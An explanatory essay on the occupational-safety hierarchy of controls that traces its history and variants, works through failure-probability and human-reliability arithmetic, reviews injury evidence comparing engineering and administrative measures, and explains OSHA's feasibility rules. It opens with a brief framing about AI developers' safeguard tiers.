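# The hierarchy of controls and whether administrative measures may substitute for engineering containment

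## The five levels of control and the question of substitution

The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways to protect people from a hazard. Employers, engineers and regulators use it to decide which measure to try first. Removing the hazard ranks highest, physical barriers rank above rules and procedures, and equipment that people wear ranks lowest. The ranking developed in workplaces, but chemical plants and nuclear facilities have their own versions. Developers of the most capable AI models now face a related choice about whether written rules for customers can count towards the safeguards that a dangerous model requires.

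Much of the argument about the hierarchy concerns the step from barriers down to procedures. Barriers tend to cost more at the outset, and some take a long time to build, so operators who must have one often ask whether a procedure would do instead.

### One solvent, five levels

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is the federal research agency for workplace injury and illness. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels, from generally most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. A small workshop can illustrate all five. Two people there clean grease off metal parts in an open tank of toxic solvent. They breathe the vapour and get the liquid on their hands.

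Elimination removes the hazard, so nobody can be exposed to it. The workshop might eliminate the solvent by buying parts that arrive clean, or by changing its machining so that the parts need no degreasing.

Substitution replaces the solvent with something safer, such as a water-based detergent. SafeWork SA, the South Australian regulator, gives the similar example of replacing solvent-based paint with water-based paint. NIOSH advises employers to compare the risks of the substitute with those of the original, and the history of solvents supports this advice. Industry adopted carbon tetrachloride as a replacement for petroleum naphtha, but it proved toxic. By 1985, some of the replacements for carbon tetrachloride, including trichloroethylene, had come under suspicion too, according to *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the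 US Congress.

Engineering controls are physical or technical features that keep a hazard from reaching people, or reduce it, without anyone having to remember a rule. The workshop could enclose the tank and fit local exhaust ventilation, a hood and fan that draw off the vapour before anyone breathes it. The use of engineered barriers to keep a hazard away from the people or systems it could harm is usually called containment.

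Administrative controls change how people work, so that exposure is shorter, rarer or less intense. NIOSH's examples include training, job rotation, rest breaks and limits on access to hazardous areas. These controls work only if people carry them out. If the two cleaners share the job equally with two colleagues, each cleaner breathes the vapour for half as long, but four people breathe it instead of two, and the air above the tank contains as much vapour as before.

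The cleaners' personal protective equipment (PPE) consists of respirators and gloves. A respirator does not protect the skin. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that PPE usually blocks one route of exposure, while a control at the source can block several. PPE also requires a programme to select it, inspect it, replace it when it wears out and train people to use it.

NIOSH ranks the first three levels highest because they control exposure without much human interaction. The order reflects how effective the levels generally are, so a well-run procedure may outperform a badly designed hood. NIOSH also expects employers to combine controls from different levels.

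### Where the ranking came from

The preference for removing a hazard over protecting the worker against it is older than the pyramid used on safety posters. In 1938 the American Standards Association issued a standard for protective equipment. The standard contained no ranking, but its commentary recommended removing the hazard where possible. The commentary used the example of granite cutting, where an exhaust system should remove the dust so that workers would not need masks. Under the 1959 revision, which moved the preference into the text, respirators were to supplement other controls, not replace them. The 1969 version made engineering measures the primary means of control "as far as feasible", and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, copied that paragraph word for word into its first standards in 1971.

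The rule had exceptions almost from the start. The 1959 text, as the Office of Technology Assessment quotes it, provided for temporary respirator use until other controls were ready and for continued use where other controls were impracticable.

Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, traces a separate line of thought, which started from accidents, to two lists from the 1970s by W. G. Johnson and William Haddon. Both men treated injury largely as the result of uncontrolled energy reaching people. Johnson listed twelve strategies and Haddon ten. Both lists included barriers between the hazard and the person, and both ended with treatment and repair after the event. Haddon's first strategy, preventing the hazard from arising at all, is the origin of today's top level. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* traces the name to the "safety decision hierarchy" of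 the safety engineer Fred Manuele, and adds that scientists have shown little interest in the hierarchy. The Office of Technology Assessment based its endorsement on the experience of health and safety professionals. Because the ranking began as a summary of practice, it needs supporting evidence wherever a great deal depends on it.

Manuele also supplied part of the case for moving safety into design. According to ISHN's *From the NIOSH Director's desk*, he reviewed more than 1,600 accident reports and found that over a third named design as a cause, but the corrective actions in them did not address the design problems. American safety engineers published a position paper on designing for safety in 1994. In July 2007 NIOSH held a three-day workshop in Washington to launch a national initiative called Prevention through Design. NIOSH's *Prevention through Design Workshop* describes the initiative's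 aim as dealing with hazards at the source or as early as possible in the life of a workplace or product. Schulte (2008) saw this as a transfer of responsibility from individual workers to the people at the top of the chain of command. Bach (2021) points out in *Prevention Through Design* that if a designer removes the hazard, the employer has no equipment to buy and no continuing programme of inspection, training and supervision to run.

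### How the versions differ

The number of levels varies between sources. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* has four because it combines elimination and substitution. Australian regulators often list isolation separately from engineering but do not rank it higher. WorkSafe Victoria's *The hierarchy of control*, for example, places substitution, isolation and engineering together on the middle level. The boundary between isolation and engineering is hard to draw consistently. SafeWork SA gives machine guards as an example of both. An Australian code of practice reproduced in Australian Mangoes' *The hierarchy of risk control* counts storing chemicals in a fume cabinet as isolation, whereas the University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* puts laboratory hoods under engineering.

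The position of warnings varies more. ANSI Z10, the American consensus standard for safety management, lists six steps and gives warnings their own level, below engineering and above administrative controls. Notre Dame's table follows the same standard but merges warnings with procedures. *MIL-STD-882C*, a US Department of Defense standard for the safety of military systems, has four steps, in this order: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training.

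Chemical engineers classify controls by how they work. *Process Safety Considerations in the Design and Scale-Up of Chemical Looping Processes* lists inherently safer design first, then passive engineered controls, active engineered controls and administrative controls, which include protective equipment. A passive control, such as a wall or a dike around a storage tank, works without any action or power. An active control has to sense something and respond to it, so it has more ways to fail.

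Jensen thinks the single ranked list is a mistake because it assumes that every type of measure has a fixed place in an order of effectiveness. He would keep only three priorities: eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, and use administrative methods. Within each, he would choose measures according to the situation. His example is a noisy room. A sign on the door is useful, but it will not protect anybody's hearing unless the employer also supplies ear protection, trains people to wear it and enforces the rule. Asking whether the sign ranks above the ear protection overlooks the fact that each depends on the other.

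Jensen's criticism does not change the distinction between engineering and administrative measures, which most of the other versions also make. However, the distinction is not always sharp. WorkSafe Victoria's description of engineering includes "changes to systems of work", which could cover many procedures. For some hazards, including noise, OSHA has ranked administrative controls equally with engineering controls.

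### Controls that straddle the levels

Some controls are hard to classify. An alarm is a piece of equipment, with a sensor, wiring and a siren, yet Notre Dame's table lists it with warnings and procedures. Suppose a detector above the tank in the solvent workshop registers too much vapour. If it sounds a siren, the cleaners are safe only if they hear it, know what it means and leave. If it shuts the lid and speeds up the fan, they are protected whether or not they notice. The siren is therefore an administrative control and the automatic lid is an active engineering control, even though the hardware is nearly identical.

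An interlock raises the opposite difficulty, because it is an engineering control that depends on procedures. It stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when a guard is open. *Injuries and Occupational Safety* describes a machine that workers cleaned by taking off the tub cover and spraying water inside after they had turned it on. The machine had no interlock to cut power to the auger motors when the cover came off. Such an interlock would have acted without anyone's decision, and *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), an OSHA worksheet, accordingly lists interlocks among engineering controls. But an interlock still needs procedures for testing and repair, and for making sure that a hurried crew does not tape down the switch.

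The worksheet counts local exhaust ventilation as an engineering control, but the Office of Technology Assessment observed that a hood protects nobody once the fan stops. More generally, the *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, notes that engineering controls rely less on individual compliance but still need proper implementation.

Almost every control depends on people, so classifying controls as equipment or paperwork is misleading. A better test is what happens at the moment of danger if nobody acts. The interlock cuts the power, provided that someone has maintained it, whereas the siren sounds but the vapour keeps rising. Maintenance can be done in advance and inspected, and a missed inspection can be made up the next day if nothing has happened in the meantime, but a missed response to the siren cannot be made up. By this test, protective equipment belongs with procedures, even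 though it is physical, because a respirator does nothing unless someone wears it. Jensen places it there, and Nancy Johnson (2024), writing for the American Industrial Hygiene Association, groups it with warnings and procedures as dependent on the worker.

NIOSH's criteria for effective engineering controls fit the same test. The best controls need little action from users and prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. A hood that workers must remember to switch on, and can switch off when it gets noisy, is partly a procedure.

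### Adding a procedure, or replacing a barrier with one

The question "May we use a procedure?" can mean several things, and a regulator's approval under one meaning does not cover the others.

The most modest proposal is to add a procedure while keeping the engineering barrier in place. For example, the owner of a workshop with an enclosed tank and exhaust might also train the cleaners and give them gloves. Such a supplement needs little justification beyond some likelihood that it will help without interfering with the barrier.

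A bolder request is to leave the barrier out permanently on the ground that another control protects just as well. If a regulator accepts this, the other control is called an equivalent measure. Australian law has a general provision of this kind. According to NT WorkSafe's *How to manage work health and safety risks*, a business may depart from the official code of practice if its own method gives an equivalent or higher standard of health and safety. Anyone who claims equivalence is making a claim about results and ought to be able to prove it.

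Or the owner may have ordered the exhaust system and want to keep working with respirators and short shifts until it arrives. That is a compensatory measure, a control used for a limited time while a required one is missing or out of order. It need not protect workers as well as the required control. The lower protection is tolerable because it is temporary, so the end date is part of the measure. Without an end date, the respirators become permanent without anyone having had to show that they are equivalent to the exhaust system.

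OSHA's practice, as the Office of Technology Assessment described it in 1985, shows how easily these categories are confused. OSHA allowed respirators against airborne contaminants in four circumstances: while the employer was installing engineering and work practice controls, where such controls were not enough to meet the exposure limit, in emergencies, and where they were not feasible. The same respirator is a compensatory measure during installation, a supplement where the controls are insufficient, and a backup in an emergency. The fourth circumstance is different because the employer may go without the controls indefinitely, without claiming that the respirator protects as well. The regulator accepts less protection because more is not feasible.

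In the early 1980s many American employers argued that if respirators protected workers as well as ventilation did, it was sensible to let firms choose the cheaper option. The logic is sound, but it depends on respirators being equally protective, and the Office of Technology Assessment replied that many kinds of protective equipment had never been shown to be effective in actual workplaces. OSHA did relax its enforcement on noise. It told its inspectors not to cite employers for exposures up to 10 decibels above the noise limit if the workers had hearing protectors and had to wear them. One researcher estimated that relying on protectors instead of engineering controls in that range would double a worker's chance of occupational hearing loss, which would mean that OSHA had accepted a less protective substitute.

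Replacing a barrier with a worker-level measure would also remove a backup, even if the two were equally reliable. Respirators can protect workers when an enclosed tank leaks, but if respirators are already the main control, workers have no backup when one fails.

### Tiers and credit

Whether one safeguard may substitute for another matters more when safeguards come in tiers. A tier is a set of safeguards that becomes mandatory once a hazard, or an AI system's capability, reaches a stated level. For example, a rule might let a workshop keep up to five litres of the solvent with simple precautions but require an enclosed tank with exhaust for any more. If an owner with twenty litres and an open tank offers job rotation and respirators instead, whether he meets the tier depends on how far the rule accepts those measures in place of the enclosed tank.

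Credit is the risk reduction that a regulator or analyst attributes to a control. It should usually be smaller than the figure on the manufacturer's label, because protective equipment tends to perform worse at work than in the laboratory. Credit can also be partial, as in OSHA's 1984 proposal to lower the limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to either 0.5 or 0.2. Employers would still have had to reach 2 fibres with engineering and work practice controls where feasible, but could have relied permanently on respirators to get from there to the new limit. In effect, OSHA was willing to credit respirators with a fourfold reduction in exposure, or a tenfold one at the stricter limit, but with no reduction above 2 fibres where other controls could achieve it.

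Multiplying the credits for separate measures can produce the same figure as an enclosure without providing equal protection. If the enclosed tank would cut each cleaner's exposure to a twentieth, the owner can claim a factor of two for rotation and ten for respirators, and so meet the tier on paper. But the combined factor of twenty holds only if both measures work on the same day, and one lax supervisor could let both lapse. Respirators also don't protect the skin, as the enclosure would have, and rotation doubles the number of people at the tank.

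A regulator who insists on the enclosure in every case avoids this kind of mistake, but will sometimes forbid an equally safe arrangement or close a workshop because a part won't arrive until next week. Accepting any procedure backed by a plausible numerical estimate, however, in practice abolishes the engineering tier. Workplace, chemical and nuclear regulators have all had to settle somewhere in between, and each has had to decide what an operator must show before a procedure may replace a required barrier.

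## Why controls that depend on people rank lower

A procedure can replace a barrier without reducing protection only if it fails about as rarely when it is needed. The usual measure of this is the probability of failure on demand. A control with a value of 0.1 fails one in every ten times it is needed.

### The arithmetic of several controls

Suppose the solvent tank in the workshop has a heater whose thermostat sticks about once in ten years. The solvent then overheats and fills the room with vapour unless someone intervenes. The owner relies on two procedures. The cleaner at the tank must watch a thermometer and switch off the heater if the reading climbs, and the supervisor must check the same thermometer every 15 minutes. Each person would miss one overheating in ten.

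To get the accident frequency, multiply the frequency of the initiating event, here the stuck thermostat, by the probability of failure of each control:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year

That is one accident in a thousand years. By the same reasoning, a third procedure of the same quality would reduce that to one in ten thousand years.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so that the supervisor is no more likely to miss the reading when the cleaner has missed it. In this workshop they are not. If the thermometer reads low, it misleads both people, and on a short-staffed afternoon both may be busy elsewhere. A single event or flaw that defeats several controls at once is a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a share β of each control's failures comes from causes that defeat all the controls together. If there are *n*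 controls, each with failure probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

((1 − β) × *p*)ⁿ + β × *p*

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it shrinks with every control added. The second term does not contain *n*, so adding controls leaves it unchanged. If β is 10 per cent, the second term is 0.01, and the accident frequency cannot fall below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or once in a thousand years.

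| Number of procedures | Years between accidents if failures are independent | Years between accidents with a 10 per cent common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 550 |
| 3 | 10,000 | about 930 |
| 4 | 100,000 | about 990 |

With four procedures, the owner would claim a hundred times the protection he had. To get below the floor, he must either remove the shared cause, for example by fitting a second thermometer, or add a control that the shared cause does not affect. If he added a cut-out that switches off the heater, has its own sensor and fails once in a hundred demands, the 550 years for two procedures would become about 55,000.

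Engineered controls can also fail from a common cause. Two cut-outs from the same faulty batch may fail together, and one careless technician can miscalibrate both. The formula applies equally to hardware and procedures, so procedures are less reliable only if people fail more often than devices do, or if colleagues who share a shift, a supervisor and a deadline tend to fail together.

### How often people fail

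Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering, estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives two principles behind all the field's methods: any task has some probability of failure even in the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that probability.

Two of the best-known methods come from the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version of its handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1983. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985, starts from a short list of generic tasks. Some of their standard values follow.

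| Task | Method | Probability of error | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step in a long written procedure with boxes to tick | THERP | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | HEART | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| Fairly routine task done quickly or with scant attention | HEART | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Checker with written instructions missing a colleague's error | THERP | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
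| Skilled operator diagnosing a fault under extreme stress | THERP | 0.25 | 0.05 to 1 |

A person following a checklist in calm conditions can therefore be as reliable as a decent piece of equipment. The trouble is that a safety procedure is often needed when conditions are bad. HEART handles this with multipliers. UKOPA (2007), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, lists several of them: an unfamiliar task can raise the error rate up to 17 times, shortage of time up to 11 times, and a signal that is hard to pick out from its background up to 10 times. The analyst estimates what proportion of each maximum effect applies and calculates

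error probability = nominal value × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

with one bracket for each adverse condition. Take the cleaner at the thermometer, and treat the job as routine and highly practised, with a nominal value of 0.02. If the solvent heats quickly enough for 40 per cent of the time-pressure effect to apply, the first bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5. If the thermometer is hard to read through the vapour and 20 per cent of that effect applies, the second is (10 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 2.8. The result is 0.02 × 5 × 2.8, or 0.28. A task that goes wrong once in fifty times on an ordinary day would go wrong more than once in four during the event for which the owner wrote the procedure. The cut-out's sensor can fail as well, but being in a hurry does not make it fail more often.

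A second person's check also helps less than it seems to. Suppose a worker skips a step with probability 0.003 and a checker misses such errors with probability 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.0003. But a checker who trusts the worker, or stands beside him during the job, tends to see the job as he does. THERP has five levels of dependence between two people's errors, from zero to complete. At the high level, the checker's probability of missing the error rises from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 0.55, and the joint probability becomes 0.00165. The check then catches 45% of the errors instead of 90%. Recent simulator research suggests that dependence also varies with the type of task and the mental work involved, which THERP's rules do not fully capture.

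These numbers look more exact than they are. THERP uses little direct data from power stations and extrapolates from other industries, military work and its developers' own judgement. HEART rests on published human-factors research. A later effort to consolidate HEART searched some 35,000 papers and found only 175 usable sources of data, although most of these were consistent with the original values. The analyst's judgement adds further uncertainty. Kohlhepp (2005), who compared three methods and reviewed one nuclear plant's analysis, identified thirteen areas in which the analyst must use judgement, including stress, timing and training. In the example above, an analyst who put the time pressure at 80 per cent instead of 40 would get 0.50 instead of 0.28. The methods are better for judging which of two situations is worse than for producing a figure to set beside a device's failure rate.

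People also break rules knowingly. A shortcut saves time and usually causes no harm, and UKOPA points out that this success encourages people to repeat it. For example, the World Health Organization has prohibited putting the cap back on a used needle for decades, but according to *Occupational Exposure Incidents Among Nursing Students*, multiple studies still identify it as the most common immediate cause of needlestick injuries. Students who learned the correct technique in class may pick up the wrong one from experienced staff on the ward. One bad example can undo the training of a whole group, so it is a common cause in the sense of the formula.

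### Comparisons from workplaces

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) for the Campbell Collaboration, is the most extensive comparison of injury rates. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and analysed 100: 16 randomised trials, 30 that compared groups before and after a change, and 54 that followed injuries over time. They concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, especially when workers don't have to decide to use them.

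Most of their results are odds ratios. A value of 1 means no effect, and 0.5 means the odds of injury were half those in the comparison group. For engineering controls in the short term, the pooled odds ratio from before-and-after studies with a comparison group was 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.75). For teaching and education it was 0.90 (0.56 to 1.46), which is compatible with no effect.

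The contrast is striking, but the first figure appears to combine only two studies, one of safer box cutters and one of better containers for used needles. The containers reduced the odds of container-related injuries (odds ratio 0.18) much more than the odds of all sharps injuries (0.85). An engineered control can be very effective against the hazard it blocks but have little effect on total injuries.

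Studies that tested both kinds of measure in a similar setting are more informative, and there are few of them:

| Setting | Engineered change | Odds ratio | Training or workshop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggers in West Virginia | Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) | Eight hours of training for company representatives, with site visits | 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27) |
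| Young, inexperienced workers opening boxes | Safer cutter | 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37) | 15-minute training session on the cutter | 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12) |
| Hospital wards | Needles with a safety device | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) | One-hour interactive workshop | 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31) |

The logging result fits the ranking best, but it comes from two separate studies, and companies that could afford the machines may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result for the cutters is in the same direction, but the confidence intervals are too wide for it to be conclusive. On the hospital wards, the workshop did better than the safer needles, but neither result was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show which works better.

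Stronger evidence on needles comes from hospitals that gave staff different amounts of choice. In two hospital studies, staff received training on the safety devices and the hospital then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 51 per cent in one study and 80 per cent in the other. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the older devices available, and injuries fell by only 22 per cent. These are comparisons over time between different hospitals, so other differences may have contributed, but they suggest that removing the old devices matters as much as supplying the new ones.

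The evidence for training is weak, and reviewers sometimes interpret it differently. In one trial, student nurses in Changsha, China, had a 60-minute lecture and a 20-minute video on needlestick injuries. *Reducing Needle Stick Injuries in Healthcare Occupations* describes what appears to be this trial and reports significantly fewer injuries among the trained students, although observers did not see them take precautions significantly more often. Dyreborg and colleagues adjusted for how the trial grouped students and found no significant effect. They noted that 22 of the 56 students dropped out and that the students reported their own injuries to their teacher.

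Measures aimed at behaviour sometimes work. At the Swedish telephone company Televerket, nearly eight hours of practical driver training cut the odds of an accident to 0.60, and three one-hour group discussions about road safety cut them to 0.53. Both results were significant. The company had agreed to act on the drivers' suggestions, so the discussions may have changed more than attitudes.

In the most impressive success for a rule, an employer of metalworkers in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who still refused after two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93 per cent, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the decline lasted for the ten years of follow-up. The study covered one workplace and had no control group, but a fall of this size is hard to put down to chance. Protective equipment is at the bottom of the hierarchy, yet here it outperformed most of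 the engineered controls in the review. The employer was willing to dismiss people, and a supervisor can see at a glance whether someone is wearing goggles, but few procedures have both advantages.

The review has a serious gap on the question of substitution. Dyreborg and colleagues found only two studies of administrative controls, strictly defined as policies and procedures, and judged the evidence insufficient. One of these studies looked at liquor stores that adopted better cash handling along with lighting and signs, so it partly tested physical changes. The review therefore supports the claim that engineering controls work better than lectures and persuasion, but it provides little evidence on whether they work better than a well-designed, enforced procedure.

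### Noise, where the evidence is thinnest

Noise is a standard example in teaching the hierarchy, with quietening the machine as the first choice and handing out earplugs as the last. In the Cochrane review *Interventions to prevent occupational noise-induced hearing loss*, Tikka, Verbeek and colleagues (2017) called the preference for this order a "general belief". They included 29 studies and found no controlled study of an engineering control in a workplace.

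They did find 107 cases without a control group, in which someone measured the noise before and after a change. New equipment lowered it by 19.7 decibels on average, and panels and curtains by 11.1. These are large improvements, since a 10-decibel reduction cuts sound energy to a tenth. But most of the measurements were of the noise at the machine immediately after the change. Design changes lowered noise levels by 9.6 decibels on average, but lowered workers' daily exposure by only 3.4 in the cases where investigators measured it.

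Hearing protectors reduced exposure by about 20 decibels, as much as the best engineering changes, but the result depended heavily on the user. In two randomised trials, workers who had been taught to insert earplugs got 8.6 decibels more protection than workers who had not, so about seven times as much sound energy reached the ears of the untaught workers. In the long run, companies whose workers used protectors well had fewer cases of hearing loss than companies whose workers used them less well (odds ratio 0.40). Training and engineering controls within the same programmes showed no similar effect. Tikka and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality and warned that a lack of proof for the other measures does not show that they fail.

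According to *Classification of audiograms in the prevention of noise-induced hearing loss*, few if any studies have tested whether engineering controls prevent hearing loss, while many have examined hearing protectors and hearing tests, partly because employers find controls higher in the hierarchy difficult to introduce. Researchers can also assign earplugs at random far more easily than they can assign engineering changes to factories. *Towards a Holistic Model Explaining Hearing Protection Device Use among Workers* notes that noise control at the source still leaves many workers exposed above a safe level, and that those workers then depend on hearing protectors, which they may wear incorrectly or not at all.

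### How engineered controls fail

An engineered control can lose its advantage if it is neglected. The heater cut-out operates only when the thermostat sticks, so a fault in it stays hidden until someone tests it. If such faults arise at random about once in 50 years, the average probability that the cut-out will fail when needed is roughly half the test interval divided by 50 years. That probability is 0.01 with yearly tests but 0.1 with a test every ten years, which is no better than relying on the cleaner to watch the thermometer.

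Deliberate defeat is worse. If a crew disables the cut-out on one shift in five because it keeps interrupting the work, the cut-out's probability of failure on demand is at least 0.2, however good the hardware is. Ventilation runs continuously, so its protection depends on the share of working hours in which it draws properly. A hood that cuts exposure to a twentieth while running, but is switched off or clogged for a tenth of the time, lets through 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 14.5 per cent of the original exposure, which is about a sevenfold reduction instead of a twentyfold one.

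Many safety needles are partly procedural controls, because they protect nobody until the user triggers a shield over the point. *Causes of Needlestick and Sharps Injuries When Using Devices* analysed 835 injuries and concluded that such devices work only if staff activate and dispose of them correctly. In *Needlestick and sharps Injuries among dental practitioners*, a survey of 423 practitioners, only 29.6 per cent said that they always used safety devices.

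Patient lifts show the same weakness. After one community hospital introduced mobile lifts and a policy of minimal manual lifting, injuries from handling patients fell by 44 per cent, but they did not fall at a medical centre in the same study. Few staff had taken up the lifts, and Dyreborg and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from a new rule that charged each unit for its injuries, which discouraged reporting. In Minnesota, a randomised trial of a machine-guarding programme found no significant effect on firms' safety scores. The trial tested inspections and advice rather than the guards themselves, so its result shows only how hard it can be to get guards fitted.

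Even the advantage of passive controls is less certain than the review's summary suggests. Dyreborg and colleagues call a control passive if it works without a decision by the worker. The controlled studies gave an odds ratio of 0.31 for passive controls. In the studies that followed injuries over time, the estimates were practically the same for passive controls (0.58) and active ones (0.55), although the active estimate was less certain and just missed statistical significance.

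### A default for cases without good data

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the full ranking, which is that measures that protect people whether or not they cooperate usually reduce injuries more than measures that depend on their cooperation. The label "engineering" is a useful but imperfect guide to which measures work without cooperation. The ranking is not an empirical law, because the Norwegian goggles and the unused lifts are exceptions, and too few studies have directly compared barriers with enforced procedures to establish one.

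The ranking has a stronger justification as a default for choosing under uncertainty, because an owner can test an engineered control more thoroughly in advance than he can test people's responses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a control fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred, he needs about 300 realistic trials without a failure. A technician can trip a cut-out 300 times in a few days, but staging 300 surprise emergencies for the cleaners would take years, and they would expect them after the first few. About 30 drills without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in ten, which is roughly the most reliability that chemical-plant analysts tend to credit to an operator's response.

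The default should therefore give way most easily where the task comes up every day, lapses are visible and failures are minor, because people soon learn from experience whether the procedure works. It should be hardest to displace where the procedure is rarely needed but its failure would cause severe harm. If a workshop's thermostat sticks once in ten years, for example, the workshop could rely on a bad procedure for a decade without an accident to reveal it.

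## Workplace law: engineering first unless it is infeasible

Workplace law requires employers to use engineering controls as far as they are feasible, and allows them to rely on weaker controls only for the exposure that remains. How much they may rely on weaker controls therefore depends on the meaning of "feasible", which American employers and regulators have argued about since the 1970s.

### From the limit to the remainder

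Suppose the air at the solvent tank averages 400 parts per million (ppm) of vapour over an eight-hour day, and the legal limit is 100. The owner must find out which controls could lower the exposure. An exhaust hood, which he can afford, would reduce it to 160 ppm. A full enclosure would reduce it to 50 ppm but would put him out of business. He must therefore install the hood, although it will not meet the limit, and the cleaners must wear respirators to bring their exposure from 160 ppm down to 100. He may not skip the hood just because they will need respirators anyway.

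OSHA's general rule on air contaminants, 29 CFR 1910.1000(e), says that "administrative or engineering controls must first be determined and implemented whenever feasible". This wording is from the version that CustomsMobile, a commercial copy of the federal regulations, checked in July 2026. The noise rule has a similar structure in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the same regulations. The respirator rule, published on OSHA's own site, differs in one important respect.

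| Rule | What must come first | What may follow | When it may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air contaminants, 1910.1000(e) | Administrative or engineering controls | Protective equipment or any other protective measures | The preferred controls cannot feasibly achieve full compliance |
| Noise, 1910.95(b)(1) | Administrative or engineering controls | Protective equipment | The preferred controls fail to bring the noise within the limits |
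| Respirators, 1910.134(a)(1) | Engineering controls, including safer materials | Respirators | Effective engineering controls are not feasible, or the employer is still installing them |

The air contaminant and noise rules rank administrative and engineering controls equally, above protective equipment. The noise limits allow eight hours a day at 90 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) but only four at 95. For example, if two workers share a job at a 95 dBA press, four hours each, and spend the rest of the day somewhere quiet, their employer complies without making the press quieter.

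Regulators favour engineering controls more strongly than these texts require. OSHA's guidance page *Chemical Hazards and Toxic Substances* describes administrative controls as appropriate in some cases where employers cannot implement engineering controls. Minnesota runs its own workplace safety programme, and Minnesota OSHA's *CPL 2 2.1 noise general industry* tells inspectors to emphasise engineering controls and rarely require worker rotation.

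When OSHA regulates toxic substances, it also ranks what it calls work practice controls with ventilation. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that these controls depend on what employees do, such as keeping lids on containers or using a filtered vacuum cleaner instead of a broom. That makes them administrative controls, but like ventilation, they keep the contaminant out of the air. For toxic substances, OSHA therefore distinguishes mainly between the controls it prefers, which keep the air clean and can include procedures, and equipment that protects one worker in dirty air.

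### Why some standards forbid rotation

For some substances, OSHA does not allow employers to rotate workers between jobs to meet the exposure limit. *When must respirators be worn*, a J. J. Keller compliance guide, gives the asbestos standard as an example. The standard for hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal used in pigments and plating, also forbids this.

Both substances cause cancer, and regulators usually assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Suppose two workers each face a 20 in 1,000 chance of cancer from a career at one job, so the expected number of cases is 0.04. If four workers share the job instead, each worker's measured exposure halves and their chance of cancer falls to 10 in 1,000. The employer may now meet the limit, but the expected number of cases is still 0.04.

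Rotating workers makes more sense for a hazard with a threshold, because it can keep each worker's exposure below the harmful level. OSHA's lead standard therefore permits rotation if the employer keeps a written schedule.

The bans on rotation reverse part of the usual hierarchy. Under the asbestos and chromium standards, an employer who has already used all feasible engineering and work practice controls may then use respirators but not rotation. Unlike rotation, a respirator that fits reduces the total amount of dust that people breathe.

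### What counts as feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to set limits for toxic substances that protect every worker from material harm to health "to the extent feasible". Congress added that phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original wording could close every business in the country.

The leading case concerned cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in twelve, had its most disabling form. In 1978 OSHA set dust limits that mills had to meet mainly through ventilation and work practices, such as special floor-sweeping methods. Under the rule, mills had four years to comply fully and had to provide respirators as a compensatory measure until then.

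OSHA estimated the cost to the industry at $656.5 million, and the manufacturers argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that "feasible" means "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore did not need a cost-benefit analysis, and could not choose a weaker limit because of one.

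Lower courts have divided feasibility into technological and economic feasibility. A limit is technologically feasible if the necessary technology is already in use, or if someone has conceived it and industry could refine and distribute it by the deadline. In practice, OSHA asks whether engineering and work practice controls can achieve the limit "in most operations most of the time". A limit is economically feasible if it does not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry, even if some marginal firms fail. OSHA presumes a limit is economically feasible if compliance costs less than 1 per cent of an industry's revenue and less than 10 per cent of its profits.

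These tests allow OSHA to require more than any firm currently achieves, but it needs substantial evidence that the requirement is feasible, which it gets mostly from site visits and surveys. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* points out that this makes it hard to demand much beyond common industry practice. If nobody in an industry has tried to build a better barrier, the lack of examples can therefore serve as evidence that one is infeasible.

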